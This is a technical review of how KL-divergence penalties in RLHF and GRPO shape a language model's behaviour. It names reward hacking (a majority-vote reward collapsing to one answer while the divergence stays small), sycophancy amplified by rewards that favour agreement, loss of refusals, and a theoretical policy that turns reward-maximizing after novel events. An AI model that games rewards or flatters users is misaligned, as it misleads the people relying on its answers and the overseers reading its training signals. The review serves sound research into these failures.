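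GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the usual contrast between forward and reverse KL doesn't carry over to the penalty. Textbooks often say that minimizing forward KL spreads probability over every plausible answer, while minimizing reverse KL picks one. But adding a forward KL penalty to the reward is a different problem from minimizing the forward KL to a target distribution, and has a different gradient. The conference version of their paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), concludes that a penalty in either direction tends to concentrate the policy on one high-reward region when the penalty is weak or the rewards are equal.

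*Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes the loss of variety under GRPO to reverse KL and proposes approximating forward KL minimization instead. The two papers' claims conflict less than they seem to, because this method constructs a target distribution over a group of sampled responses and then fits the policy to it. Its results therefore don't show that a forward KL penalty toward the reference model would help.

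### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, shows why it matters whether a bias towards one objective comes from the reference model or from the reward. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026) review evidence of sycophancy in general assistants, medical conversations and theorem proving. Some earlier studies found that certain kinds of sycophancy increase after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and suggested that the people who compare responses tend to prefer agreeable ones. Shapira and colleagues note that most existing remedies are empirical, and base their own on an analysis of how preference training amplifies sycophancy.

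The odds formula separates inherited sycophancy from amplified sycophancy. Suppose the reference model agrees with a mistaken user 90% of the time and corrects the user 10% of the time. If both responses earn the same reward, the trained model inherits the 90% rate. If agreeing earns 0.1 more reward than correcting, the rate rises to 91% at β = 1, 96% at β = 0.1 and almost 100% at β = 0.01. A strong penalty therefore limits how much a reward that favours agreement can amplify sycophancy.

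The same strong penalty is a drawback when the reward is right. If the reward for correcting the user is 0.1 higher than for agreeing, the model still agrees 89% of the time at β = 1 and 77% of the time at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01 it almost always corrects the user. So developers who know only that their trained model is sycophantic can't tell whether to raise or lower β. They can find out by measuring how often the reference model agrees and which response the reward model scores higher.

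### When a lean is useful

Removing every lean from the reference model would be a mistake, as the experiment with pure entropy showed. One of those leans is towards grammatical text over gibberish, and nobody wants equal proportions of the two. Korbak and colleagues (2022) interpret the KL penalty as Bayesian inference, in which a person starts with a prior belief and revises it in the light of evidence. The reference model is the prior, the exponential of the reward divided by β is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the revised belief. If the reference model favours A over B by 90/10, strong evidence is therefore needed to make B as likely as A. At β = 1, under the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, 90% of people would have to prefer B.

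This is a good defence of the reference model's lean when its answer frequencies contain information that the reward lacks. If 90% of its answers to a medical question recommend the standard treatment, that probably reflects knowledge in its training text, and a reward model that scores an alternative slightly higher could easily be wrong. The defence is weaker for a choice between objectives. A model may write long answers because its training text was long, which is weak evidence of how long users want its answers to be.

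The comparison with Bayesian inference also fails as data accumulate. More observations normally outweigh a prior eventually, but more human comparisons make the reward estimate more accurate without widening the reward gap, so the reference model's lean persists. That is why Xiao and colleagues still find a bias with a perfect reward model. Only β changes the relative weight of prior and evidence, and developers often choose it for other reasons, such as stable training. GX-Chen and colleagues recommend first deciding which distribution the trained model should have, then designing the reward and the penalty to produce it.

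### Correcting the lean

Adding an entropy bonus can weaken the reference model's bias toward one objective without removing it. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimal policy for an objective with both a KL penalty, with coefficient β, and an entropy bonus, with coefficient η. When two responses have equal rewards, the policy's odds between them are the reference model's odds raised to the power β/(β + η). If β and η are both 0.5, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so the split is 75/25 instead of 90/10. However, the bonus raises the share of every rare response, including meaningless ones.

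Their main proposal, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), is more selective because it changes only the rewards of good responses. Developers first set a reward threshold for "good". The algorithm then compares the sampled responses above the threshold and uses the one most likely under the reference model as the anchor. Every other response above the threshold receives the anchor's reward plus β times the logarithm of the anchor's probability divided by that response's probability, both under the reference model. Responses below the threshold keep their original rewards.

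In the 90/10 example, suppose both kinds earn a reward of 1 and β is 0.1. With A as the anchor, B's reward rises to 1 + 0.1 × ln 9, or about 1.22. That lead of 0.22 is exactly what an even split requires. The correction grows in proportion to β, so the optimal split is even at any value of β.

With MARA, many of the runs on the task of picking 1 or 2 ended close to an even split while still producing valid answers. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on open-ended questions and scored it with a reward model not used in training. It scored 1.32 with GRPO, 1.45 with MARA and reverse KL, and 1.60 with MARA and forward KL. The average number of distinct kinds of answer was 3.96 with GRPO, 4.14 with MARA and reverse KL, and 4.62 with MARA and forward KL. The standard errors were about 0.25, so the increase with reverse KL could be chance. A measure of variety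 in meaning did not improve.

MARA gives equal probability to individual responses rather than to objectives. If nine good responses serve objective A and one serves objective B, the target probabilities are still split 90/10 between A and B. The threshold also applies to the total reward, so a response that serves only a lightly weighted objective may not qualify for the correction. To balance objectives, developers would have to define the kinds of response and apply the correction to each kind as a whole.

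*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes inverse probability scaling, which divides each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it. This gives rare outcomes more weight, and the policy settles on probabilities proportional to the rewards. Two outcomes with equal rewards end up with an even split, and rewards of 1 and 0.5 lead to a 67/33 split. Adding a KL penalty moves the result back toward the reference model, so a developer who wants to correct the reference model's preference for one objective has to keep the penalty's coefficient, β, small.

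Another remedy is to penalize the policy's distance from several reference models at once. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves that a weighted sum of reverse KL penalties is equivalent to a single penalty toward the geometric average of the reference models. A response's probability under this average is the product of its probabilities under the reference models, each raised to the power of that model's weight, rescaled so that the probabilities of all responses add up to 1.

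Suppose one reference model splits 90/10 in favour of A, another splits 90/10 in favour of B, and the two have equal weights. Their geometric average before rescaling is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.3, for both A and B, so the combined reference is 50/50. Models with unequal leans can also average to 50/50. For example, a 90/10 model and a 20/80 model do so if the first has a weight of about 0.39 and the second about 0.61. If both models lean toward A, no choice of weights produces an even split.

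Geometric averaging also favours responses that are fairly likely under both models, which could make compromises more common. Suppose one model gives response A 90% of the time, B 1% and a compromise 9%, while the other gives A 1%, B 90% and the compromise 9%. An ordinary average would leave the compromise at 9%, but the geometric average raises it to 32%, with A and B at 34% each.

Averaging corrects only the reference model. If A's reward is then 1 higher than B's and β is 0.1, the policy still gives A 99.995% of the time, as it would with any even reference model. Developers also need a second model that leans the other way, which they may have to train. Two models with opposite leans overall may still both favour A on medical questions, and the combined reference will then favour A there too, because the averaging happens separately for each prompt.

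## How an objective can be lost while the penalty stays small

A response's KL divergence from the reference model is a sum with one term per token. Each term depends only on the two models' probabilities for the next token, regardless of what that token does in the response. Shifting probability from "big" to "large" therefore adds as much to the sum as shifting it from "yes" to "no", if the probabilities are the same in both cases.

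Suppose a 300-token response consists of 300 choices between two equally likely words, and training shifts each choice from 50/50 to 57/43. Each shift adds about 0.01 nats to the KL divergence from the reference model, or about 3 nats in total, although few readers would notice the difference. Now suppose the reference model has a 50% chance of refusing each request, and its first token determines whether it refuses. A policy that always refuses, using the same wording as the reference model's refusals, has a divergence of only 0.69 nats. An objective that depends on a few tokens, such as answering requests at all, can therefore be lost while the KL penalty stays small.

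Several theoretical papers describe how a policy can lose an objective while the KL penalty stays small, or how it can gain reward at small KL without improving. None of them analyses a weighted sum of separate rewards, so applying their results to the balance among objectives is mostly inference. The closest case they analyse is a reward that trades correct answers against mistakes.

### Long attempts and short decisions

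*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) applies this per-token accounting to models that check their own work. It divides a response into attempts at an answer and decisions to stop or try again. The proof treats each decision as a single step, so three attempts of 200 tokens each contribute 600 terms to the sum, while three decisions contribute three. If the divergence per token is similar throughout, the penalty on an attempt is about 200 times the penalty on a decision, and this ratio grows in proportion to the attempt's length. Real decisions take several tokens, as in "Let me recompute", so the gap is smaller in practice but still large.

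The researchers see this imbalance as helpful. The reward for a correct final answer acts equally on attempts and decisions, but the penalty mainly restrains the attempts, so the model can still learn when to reject its own answer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiplication and tested it on problems of other sizes. On three-digit by six-digit problems, it reached 90% accuracy with reinforcement learning and 49% with supervised training on examples of self-correction. They estimated that the reinforcement-learning model still rejected 40–60% of its wrong answers on the hardest problems, while the supervised model rejected almost none. These results fit their theory, but they did not vary β, so the experiment doesn't show that the penalty caused the difference.

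The same freedom could do harm if the reward favours the wrong decision. Suppose developers want a model to give thorough answers and to refuse dangerous requests. Thoroughness depends on hundreds of tokens, but a refusal may depend on the first few, so the refusals could be easier to lose. Losing them would still add to the penalty, which weights every nat equally wherever it occurs. If the reference model refuses a dangerous request 99.99% of the time, a policy that always complies has a divergence of 9.2 nats, but at β = 0.01 the penalty is only 0.09.

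### Collapse in the final answer

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of collapse in mathematics training without an answer key. In the majority-vote method it examines, the model samples several solutions to a problem, and each solution earns a reward if its final answer matches the most common one. A model can earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every problem.

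This happened in their runs, which used open models of up to 7 billion parameters, eight solutions per problem and β = 0.005. Accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply, until the model gave the same final answer across whole batches of problems. In extended runs, accuracy ended near zero while the KL divergence stayed low. The divergence had risen sharply on answer tokens but much more slowly on reasoning tokens.

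The reward depends only on the final answer, so changing the reasoning as well would add to the penalty without adding to the reward. The paper states this as a lemma, though its proof is an informal comparison of how many tokens change. The penalty for changing only the answer can be small. If the reference model gives a particular answer once in 1,000 responses, always giving it adds 6.9 nats to the KL divergence. At β = 0.005, that is a penalty of 0.035, while the change can raise the reward by almost 1. Averaged over a 1,000-token solution, the divergence is only 0.007 nats per token, which would be easy to overlook in a training log.

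To block the shortcut, Ye and colleagues stopped the reward from acting directly on the answer tokens, so it could change the answer only by changing the reasoning. Training then stayed stable, and accuracy was close to that of runs with a real answer key. Letting a quarter of the reward signal reach the answer tokens was also safe, but letting half through caused a gradual decline, and letting three quarters through caused a rapid collapse.

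This was reward hacking, because agreement is a poor proxy for correctness, and runs with a real answer key did not collapse. The result shows that a low KL divergence is not evidence that a model still performs its task, though it doesn't show that two accurate rewards would displace each other.

The researchers also prove, in a simplified model, that the collapsed state is stable. Once every sampled answer is the same, all earn the same reward, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce. The proof covers only the reward, so it does not rule out the KL penalty pulling the policy back.

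### When a model stops answering

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why that pull can fail. They study a reward meant to discourage invented answers, which gives 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The best policy under this reward answers only when its chance of being correct is above λ/(1 + λ), or about 82% if λ is 4.5. They prove that training with a KL penalty can instead lead a model to abstain on nearly every question, including ones it would get right.

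Let p be the policy's probability of answering a question, v the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), and v₀ the same log-odds for the reference model. Let m be the expected reward for answering. Training pushes v in proportion to two terms:

from the reward: p(1 − p) × m

from the penalty: −β × p(1 − p) × (v − v₀)

Both terms contain p(1 − p), which approaches zero as the model stops answering. At p = 0.0001, it is 2,500 times smaller than at p = 0.5. The distance v − v₀ grows as p falls, but far too slowly to compensate. The penalty therefore barely pulls the model back when it is furthest from the reference model on this choice.

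The two terms cancel when v = v₀ + m/β, which is the odds formula again. When β is small, the model would end up close to the best policy if every question had its own independent v. Che and colleagues show that, in the class of models they analyse, collapse requires three conditions: answering everything must lose points on average, abstaining must be an action the model can choose during training, and the questions must share a confidence signal with a limited range. Through this shared signal, learning to abstain on hard questions also makes the model abstain on easy ones.

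They also derive a critical coefficient, below which abstaining on everything scores better than the reference model:

β_crit = (reference model's average loss per question) / (average of ln(1/(1 − p₀)))

Here p₀ is the reference model's probability of answering, and the denominator is the KL divergence of a policy that always abstains. Suppose the reference model answers 88% of questions, regardless of difficulty, and 55% of its answers are correct. With λ = 4.5, it loses an average of 1.475 points per answer, or 1.30 per question. The policy that always abstains has a divergence of 2.12 nats, so the critical coefficient is about 0.61. If the reference model answered 99.9% of questions, the critical coefficient would still be 0.21. Che and colleagues give the usual range of β as 0.001 to 0.05, and conclude that the critical coefficient is above this range in realistic cases.

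A policy that answers selectively could still score better than one that always abstains. The critical coefficient therefore shows only that the penalty is too small to rule out total abstention. Training reaches total abstention because of the shared signal and the vanishing forces.

Forward KL would keep the model answering some questions. Its push on v is β × (p₀ − p), which doesn't contain the factor p(1 − p) and stays close to β × p₀ as the model stops answering. In the example with an 88% answer rate, this push balances the reward's push at p ≈ 0.6% when β = 0.01. This floor is roughly proportional to β, much like the rare option's share under forward KL in the work of GX-Chen and colleagues. In an example from Che and colleagues, who use the opposite names for the two directions, reverse KL with the same β gives a floor of about 10^−13, which training would take exponentially long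 to reach. A 0.6% answer rate is still a severe loss, but it leaves some answers for the model to learn from.

GRPO can distort the objective further. When the model answers so rarely that a group of samples contains at most one answer, GRPO's normalization gives that answer a training signal whose size doesn't depend on λ, which the designers chose to balance answering against avoiding mistakes. The model then learns as if λ were 1, which lowers the threshold for answering from 82% to 50%.

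The researchers tested the theory on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, using a mix of trivia questions on which answering everything would lose points. The model's first token had to be either a signal to answer or a refusal. On 500 held-out questions that it usually got right, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still correct 94–97% of the time. In a control, they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, and the median on the 500 questions stayed at 1.000. Someone reading the training log would not have seen the problem, because average reward rises from below zero toward zero as a model stops answering.

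A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly, stayed collapsed for roughly 6,000 steps and then recovered on most of the questions. The collapse can therefore be temporary, though few developers would wait that long. Both models came from the same family. The researchers built the question mixture to meet the first condition and did not test refusals written in free text. Their proof of the collapse over time doesn't cover ordinary Transformers, whose answers and refusals share parameters, so the evidence for those models is experimental.

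The proposed remedy is to require an answer and a confidence estimate during training, and to let the system withhold low-confidence answers only after deployment. With this method, the smaller model answered about 80% of questions, up from 47%, and accuracy also rose.

This result is the closest in this section to objective collapse, because developers want a model both to answer questions and to avoid mistakes. But the two goals share one reward, and the experiments do not show what would happen with separately measured rewards.

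### A small coefficient and a limited model

In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) considers a reward of 1 for valid answers and 0 for invalid ones. As β approaches zero, the ideal policy approaches the reference model with its invalid answers removed. Under the odds formula, the valid answers keep their relative proportions because their rewards are equal.

A real model may be unable to represent this ideal policy. One policy's training objective exceeds another's by the difference in their shares of valid answers, minus β times the difference in their KL divergences from the reference model. When β is small, even a slight advantage in validity outweighs a large departure from the reference model. A model can easily reach high validity by memorizing a few valid answers, whereas reproducing the whole mix requires coordinating its choices at every token. Dymetman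 proves the limit and the comparison, but presents the resulting collapse only as a qualitative prediction.

He illustrates it with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last symbols match, so 9 of the 27 sequences are valid. The policy is deliberately restricted so that its choice of last symbol can depend only on the second symbol. The reference model doesn't have this restriction and produces valid sequences about 35% of the time.

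| β | What the trained policy produces |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 in 37% of cases, with the rest spread over many sequences |
| 0.2 | 000 in 63%, 111 in 20% and 222 in 14% |
| 0.1 | 000 in 97% |
| 0.05 | 000 in 99.3% |

The handicap explains why the policy settles on sequences such as 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by copying the previous symbol. It doesn't fully explain the collapse onto 000 alone. A policy that mixes the three can be valid every time and have a lower KL divergence than one that gives only 000, so the mixture scores higher at any positive β. The optimizer must therefore have contributed to the collapse. Dymetman also found collapse at small β when the policy had no handicap.

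Among the handicapped policies, the one closest to the ideal mix in forward KL gives valid sequences only 39% of the time, so a developer who needs nearly every answer to be valid might reasonably prefer the collapsed policy. The paper uses only one reward, and its example extends to multiple objectives only if the valid answers differ in which objectives they serve.

### Large rewards for rare errors

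*Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that a policy can also earn a very high reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model. The paper treats the measured reward as the sum of real quality and an error. The result depends on how quickly extreme rewards become rare under the reference model. As the reward increases, its probability falls at least exponentially in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, and more slowly than any exponential in a heavy-tailed one.

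Suppose the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, with the probability of a reward above t equal to 1/t³. A policy could copy the reference model 99% of the time and otherwise give responses with rewards above 1,000. Those responses alone would add at least 10 to the average reward, but the KL divergence would be only 0.15 nats. If the policy instead gave responses with rewards above 100,000 once in 10,000 times, they would still add at least 10, and the divergence would fall to 0.0024 nats. The paper proves that for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, some policy exceeds any chosen average reward while staying within any chosen KL divergence, however small.

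If the extreme rewards come from errors and real quality is light-tailed, average quality ends up no higher than the reference model's. But when rewards are light-tailed, a small KL divergence permits only a small gain in reward. The paper also proves that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, real quality increases without limit as β approaches zero.

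The theorem shows that bad policies exist but not that training finds them. Under a heavy-tailed reward, the odds formula gives no optimal policy, because its normalizing sum is infinite. The researchers expect that with an ordinary penalty, reward and KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, which might still improve quality. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did for their style tasks. Capping the reward prevents the problem but can create another if large differences in reward are real, as with a trading system's profits.

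The researchers tested two open reward models and found that their scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They then searched for token sequences that would earn unusually high rewards from one of the models. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have a divergence of over 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward, so the penalty would have worked well in this case. But the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and light tails are not enough if errors in the reward are related to quality. The researchers suggest this relationship explains why earlier experiments found quality falling under heavy optimization.

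The proof has limited implications for balancing several objectives. A heavy-tailed error in one reward would normally make the weighted sum heavy-tailed too, so the total could rise without any objective improving. But the policies in the proof leave almost every response unchanged, so the model would keep the reference model's balance between objectives while failing to gain the improvement the developers were training for.

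### When the reference model is an imitation

The reference model is usually an imitation of human writing. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to an imitation does not guarantee staying close to the people it imitates. Suppose the people never take a certain action, but the reference model gives it a probability of 1%. The forward KL from the people's behaviour to the reference model is only 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the reference model has a penalty of zero, yet its KL divergence from the people is infinite because it sometimes takes the action they never take.

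Their main theorem concerns situations unlike anything in the training data. The reference model is an idealized Bayesian learner that assigns weight to every computable explanation of the people's behaviour, with more weight for shorter programs. One explanation is that they behave normally until some new event occurs and then do whatever maximizes the reward. Past data can't rule this out, because the event has never happened. If the program for this explanation is 100 bits longer than the program for always behaving normally, it keeps at least 2^−100 times the weight. A policy that follows it after the event has a KL divergence from the reference model of at most about 69 nats over its entire remaining lifetime. A target of 10 nats per response, like the one Ziegler and colleagues set for cheerful text, would allow 70 nats over seven responses.

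More training data hardly helps, because simple new events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Only a fairly tight limit on lifetime KL divergence would be reliable.

The argument that this is dangerous also assumes that near-maximal reward requires harmful behaviour, that the policy can discover that behaviour, and that a short program can describe it. The researchers acknowledge that systems at the time were too weak to show the predicted failure in full, but they did fine-tune a language model with Mixtral-8x7B, a large open model, as the reference. Mixtral tended not to assign very low probability to simple behaviours, and the trained policy exploited this, with results they call bad but not catastrophic. The experiment did not establish that high-reward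 policies are simple, which the argument also requires.

The theorem's mechanism could also apply to competing objectives, although the theorem isn't about them. Even if people always weigh helpfulness against harm, the reference model's training data may contain no examples of them doing so for an unfamiliar kind of request. The reference model might then give some probability to a response that is helpful but ignores harm, and reinforcement learning could make that response more likely while adding only modestly to the KL penalty.

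Cohen and colleagues recommend changing the reference model rather than replacing KL with another distance. They argue that total variation distance, which measures how much two policies' probabilities differ, would give poor results even if the reference model imitated people perfectly. Their proposed reference model requests human help when it is uncertain, instead of spreading probability over everything the people might do. In theory this avoids the problem, but the exact method requires too much computation to run, and they had no practical approximation to test.

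## Experiments that vary the strength of the penalty

Training the same model at several values of β shows how much of its earlier behaviour the KL penalty preserves and how much improvement it prevents. Almost all of these experiments use a single reward, so they test whether the model keeps abilities and habits that the reward ignores or works against.

### Early results

An early study by Gao and colleagues, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), measured how quality changes as a policy moves away from the reference model. A fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human annotators and provided a standard for judging the reward model used in training. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined.

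*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the formula for this curve:

gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants that depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data used to train it. The score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level when d is e times as large, or when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large. If quality peaks at 10 nats, the policy has lost all its gains by about 74 nats. A larger β can keep the policy on the rising part of the curve, but the best distance differs from one reward model to another.

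The same formula fits DPO (direct preference optimization) and similar methods, which train the policy on people's comparisons of responses without a separate reward model. In those experiments, policies with less room to change, because the model was small or the KL budget was tight, relied more on simple features such as length. A strong penalty might therefore favour whichever objective a simple change can serve, though the experiments did not test competing objectives.

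OpenAI wanted InstructGPT to follow instructions well and maintain its performance on public language benchmarks, but reinforcement learning made the benchmark results worse. According to *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), OpenAI used a KL penalty to limit over-optimization of the reward model. To repair the benchmark results, the paper says, it also added a separate term that kept training the model on pretraining text. OpenAI evidently did not rely on the KL penalty alone to preserve skills that the reward left out.

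The KL coefficient, β, still mattered with the pretraining term in place. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), human ratings were best when β was about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor at 0 and 2. At β = 2, at least a hundred times the best value, the penalty was strong enough to spoil the improvement that training was meant to produce.

### Training toward one side of a disagreement

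Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models to favour one side of a disagreement about values and measured what happened to the other side. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable options each, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving it flexible. The questions cover six cultural dimensions: attitudes to authority, individual against group, tolerance of uncertainty, achievement against care, long-term against short-term thinking, and indulgence against restraint. The researchers trained a separate model toward each side of each dimension, for twelve runs per setting. They kept 1,536 questions for testing, including every question about work or family.

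They measured each model's default, steerability and recognition. The default is the option the model prefers when the prompt names no value. Steerability is the share of questions on which it follows both an instruction to answer from one side and an instruction to answer from the other. Recognition is the share on which it can identify the option that matches each side.

Supervised fine-tuning has no KL penalty, so it shows what happens without one. On GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, the models were choosing the trained side on nearly all held-out questions early in the first pass through the data. This happened in both directions on all six dimensions, even where the original model had leaned the other way. On Llama-3.1, steerability fell from 88% to 0.9% and recognition from 76% to 11%. The results were almost the same for work and family questions, so the model had learned a general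 preference for one side rather than answers to particular questions.

The models lost less of their ability to take the requested side when they answered in their own words. A language model rated these answers on a seven-point scale, where 4 is balanced and 7 is full agreement with the requested side. When the prompt asked for the side opposed to training, the average rating after training was 5.12. At one earlier checkpoint, the model chose the trained option under both instructions on almost every multiple-choice question but could still argue for the other side in prose, so a multiple-choice test alone would have overstated the loss.

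With DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, the researchers compared β = 2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05. The model's default moved almost completely to the trained side at every coefficient. A stronger penalty did preserve steerability, the model's ability to take the other side when asked, which stayed above 80% at β = 2 but fell below 25% at β = 0.05. One likely reason for the shift in the default is that every comparison in the training data favoured the same side. Under the Bradley–Terry model, unanimous preference implies an unlimited reward gap, which no fixed β can offset.

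### The coefficient sweep on Llama-3.1

The RLHF experiments on Llama-3.1 show in the most detail how β affects the default. Dierking and colleagues trained a reward model for each side of each dimension and ran reinforcement learning at eight coefficients. Their coefficients are the inverse of β, so the table converts them to β. The last column gives the probability that the trained models, when asked to choose, still put on the two answer letters rather than on other text.

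| β | Held-out questions with the trained side preferred | Probability on the two answer letters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 13% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.02 | 90% | 41% |
| 0.01 | 91% | 36% |
| 0.005 | 96% | 29% |
| 0.002 | 86% | 41% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 41% |

The 52% at β = 0.2 is an average over runs trained toward opposite sides, so it does not show that the model was balanced. At coefficients of 0.05 and above, the model's default tended to stay on the side that the reference model favoured, whichever side the researchers rewarded. At β = 0.1, for example, both runs on authority ended up favouring equal voice, and both runs on indulgence and restraint ended up favouring indulgence. One run in each pair therefore matched its training and the other did not, which produces an average near 50%. The strong penalty had preserved the reference model's lean, as the odds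 formula predicts.

The formula also helps explain why some models crossed over to the trained side at smaller coefficients than others. The reward model for accepting hierarchy scored its side higher by a median of 0.42, and the model trained with it reached the trained side once β fell to 0.02. The reward model for achievement scored its side higher by only 0.08, and the model trained with it reached the trained side at 0.005 and 0.002. If the original odds were similar, a reward gap one fifth as large should need a β one fifth as large. The results match this only roughly, because the tested coefficients were far apart and the original odds may have differed. Contrary to the formula, the model trained for achievement was not on the trained side at β = 0.001. Each setting had only one run, so chance could account for some of the irregularities.

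Disagreement among annotators did little to restrain a weakly penalized model unless the annotators were almost evenly split. The researchers simulated disagreement by reversing the preferred option in some training questions. At β = 0.001, the trained side won 93% of held-out questions when 25% of the labels were reversed, about the same as with unanimous labels. With 45% reversed, it still won 70%. The median reward gaps were then at most 0.01, but at this β a gap of 0.01 is enough to multiply the odds by e^(0.01/0.001), or about 22,000.

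The evidence on whether a stronger penalty preserves steerability is mixed. In multiple-choice tests, steerability fell at every coefficient, and faster at smaller ones. In prose, the average rating for following an instruction started at 6.28 and ended between 4.30 and 5.50, with the lowest ratings at the stronger penalties (4.31 at β = 0.1, compared with 5.38 at β = 0.001). A larger β therefore did not preserve the model's ability to argue for either side in prose, even though it kept the model's unprompted default closer to its starting point.

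The way the researchers computed the penalty may explain this. They calculated both the reward and the KL divergence from the relative probabilities of the two options, so the penalty did not change if training made both options less likely but kept their ratio the same. The original model had put 91–95% of its probability on the two answer letters, and the trained models put 41% or less on them at every value of β. An ordinary KL penalty covers every possible response and would have discouraged this shift to other text. The sweep is therefore good evidence about how β affects the choice between two options, but weaker evidence about how well a full KL penalty preserves the rest of a model's behaviour.

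### Repairing a lost ability

A model that fails to take the other side may be unable to tell which answer fits that side, or it may be able to tell but not comply. Dierking and colleagues found that on most questions where steering failed, the model also failed to recognize the fitting answer. They then took the Llama-3.1 models that had lost their steerability through supervised fine-tuning and trained them only to identify which option matched a described value. Recognition rose from 11% to 94% and steerability from 0.9% to 95%, while the models still preferred the side favored by the fine-tuning by default on 90% of questions.

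The repair was uneven. The model trained toward short-term thinking kept its default on only 35% of questions. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so some of the gain may have come from practice on a closely related task. However, steerability in prose also recovered, to 6.63 on the seven-point scale, slightly above the original model's 6.28. Many of the repaired models again put little probability on the answer letters, but the five that put at least half of their probability on those letters had an average steerability of 95%.

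The researchers found a similar pattern with political survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans disagreed. Supervised fine-tuning toward one group reduced steerability from 46% to 31%, and recognition training raised it to 66%.

Developers can thus restore an ability by training on it directly, without pulling the whole model back toward the reference model. The experiment started only from models with supervised training, so it does not show whether this also works after RLHF.

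### What a strong penalty costs

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, varied the penalty in a setting small enough to analyse. They trained a one-layer transformer to find routes through a network of 100 points and rewarded every valid route equally. Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on the pairs of start and end points used in training, but it kept losing variety until it gave only one route for each pair. Further training then also reduced its accuracy on new pairs. With a KL penalty, the model kept many routes but never became fully accurate on the training pairs. Raising the penalty's coefficient increased variety and lowered training accuracy.

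Their theorem gives the condition that the model's probabilities satisfy when training settles. The probability of each next step is either zero or proportional to:

the reference model's probability × exp(chance that the step belongs to a valid route / β)

This is the odds formula applied to one step at a time. Suppose only one next step can lead to the destination, the model always finishes the route correctly after taking it, and the reference model chooses it 1% of the time. At β = 0.5, the trained model chooses it only about 7% of the time, even though every other step fails. If the reference model chose it half the time, the trained model would choose it 88% of the time. The penalty is therefore most useful when the reference model already performs reasonably well, as the paper also concludes.

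How much the penalty reduces performance depends on the task. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments on pretraining formats, a coefficient of 0.01 preserved some variety under PPO without noticeably reducing accuracy. In the route-finding task, the model also had to stop taking invalid steps that the reference model still took, so staying close to it meant keeping some of its mistakes.

Long GRPO runs often end in a sharp loss of accuracy. In *PrAg-PO*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether raising the KL coefficient β from 0.001 to 0.04 would prevent this in mathematics training. The larger penalty delayed the loss, but the model was much less accurate than one trained with their own method, which has no KL penalty and instead varies the wording and answer format of the prompts. They attribute the lower accuracy to the penalty keeping the policy too close to the original model. The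 comparison between the two methods does not isolate how much raising β lowered accuracy.

The method in *PrAg-PO* also uses two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for following the requested format. When the researchers removed the format reward but kept the varied prompts, the model largely ignored the format instructions and wrote in its usual free form. Training also broke down earlier, at about 1,500 steps. These runs had no KL penalty, so they don't show whether one would have helped.

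### When a small divergence hides a loss

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, tested whether the penalty could stop a mathematics model from getting worse with further training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model without a KL penalty until its score on a set of competition problems peaked. When they continued without the penalty, the training reward kept rising while the competition score fell. The reward checked for correct answers in both cases, so a faulty reward did not cause the decline. The model was learning ways of solving the training problems that did not work as well on new ones.

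The researchers then restarted training from the best checkpoint and also used it as the reference model. Coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the decline, while a coefficient of 1 prevented both the decline and further improvement. Performance deteriorated rapidly when they used the original pretrained model as the reference, so the more recent, capable version was the better reference.

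The penalty uses the reverse KL from the reference model, which misses some of the policy's divergence. As β increased, the reverse KL shrank sharply, but the forward KL shrank much more slowly. Suppose the reference model uses two methods equally often, and the policy's use of the second falls from 1% to 0.01%. The reverse KL rises only from 0.64 to 0.69 nats, while the forward KL rises from 1.61 to 3.91 nats. A developer who monitors only the reverse KL could easily miss that the policy has almost stopped using the second method.

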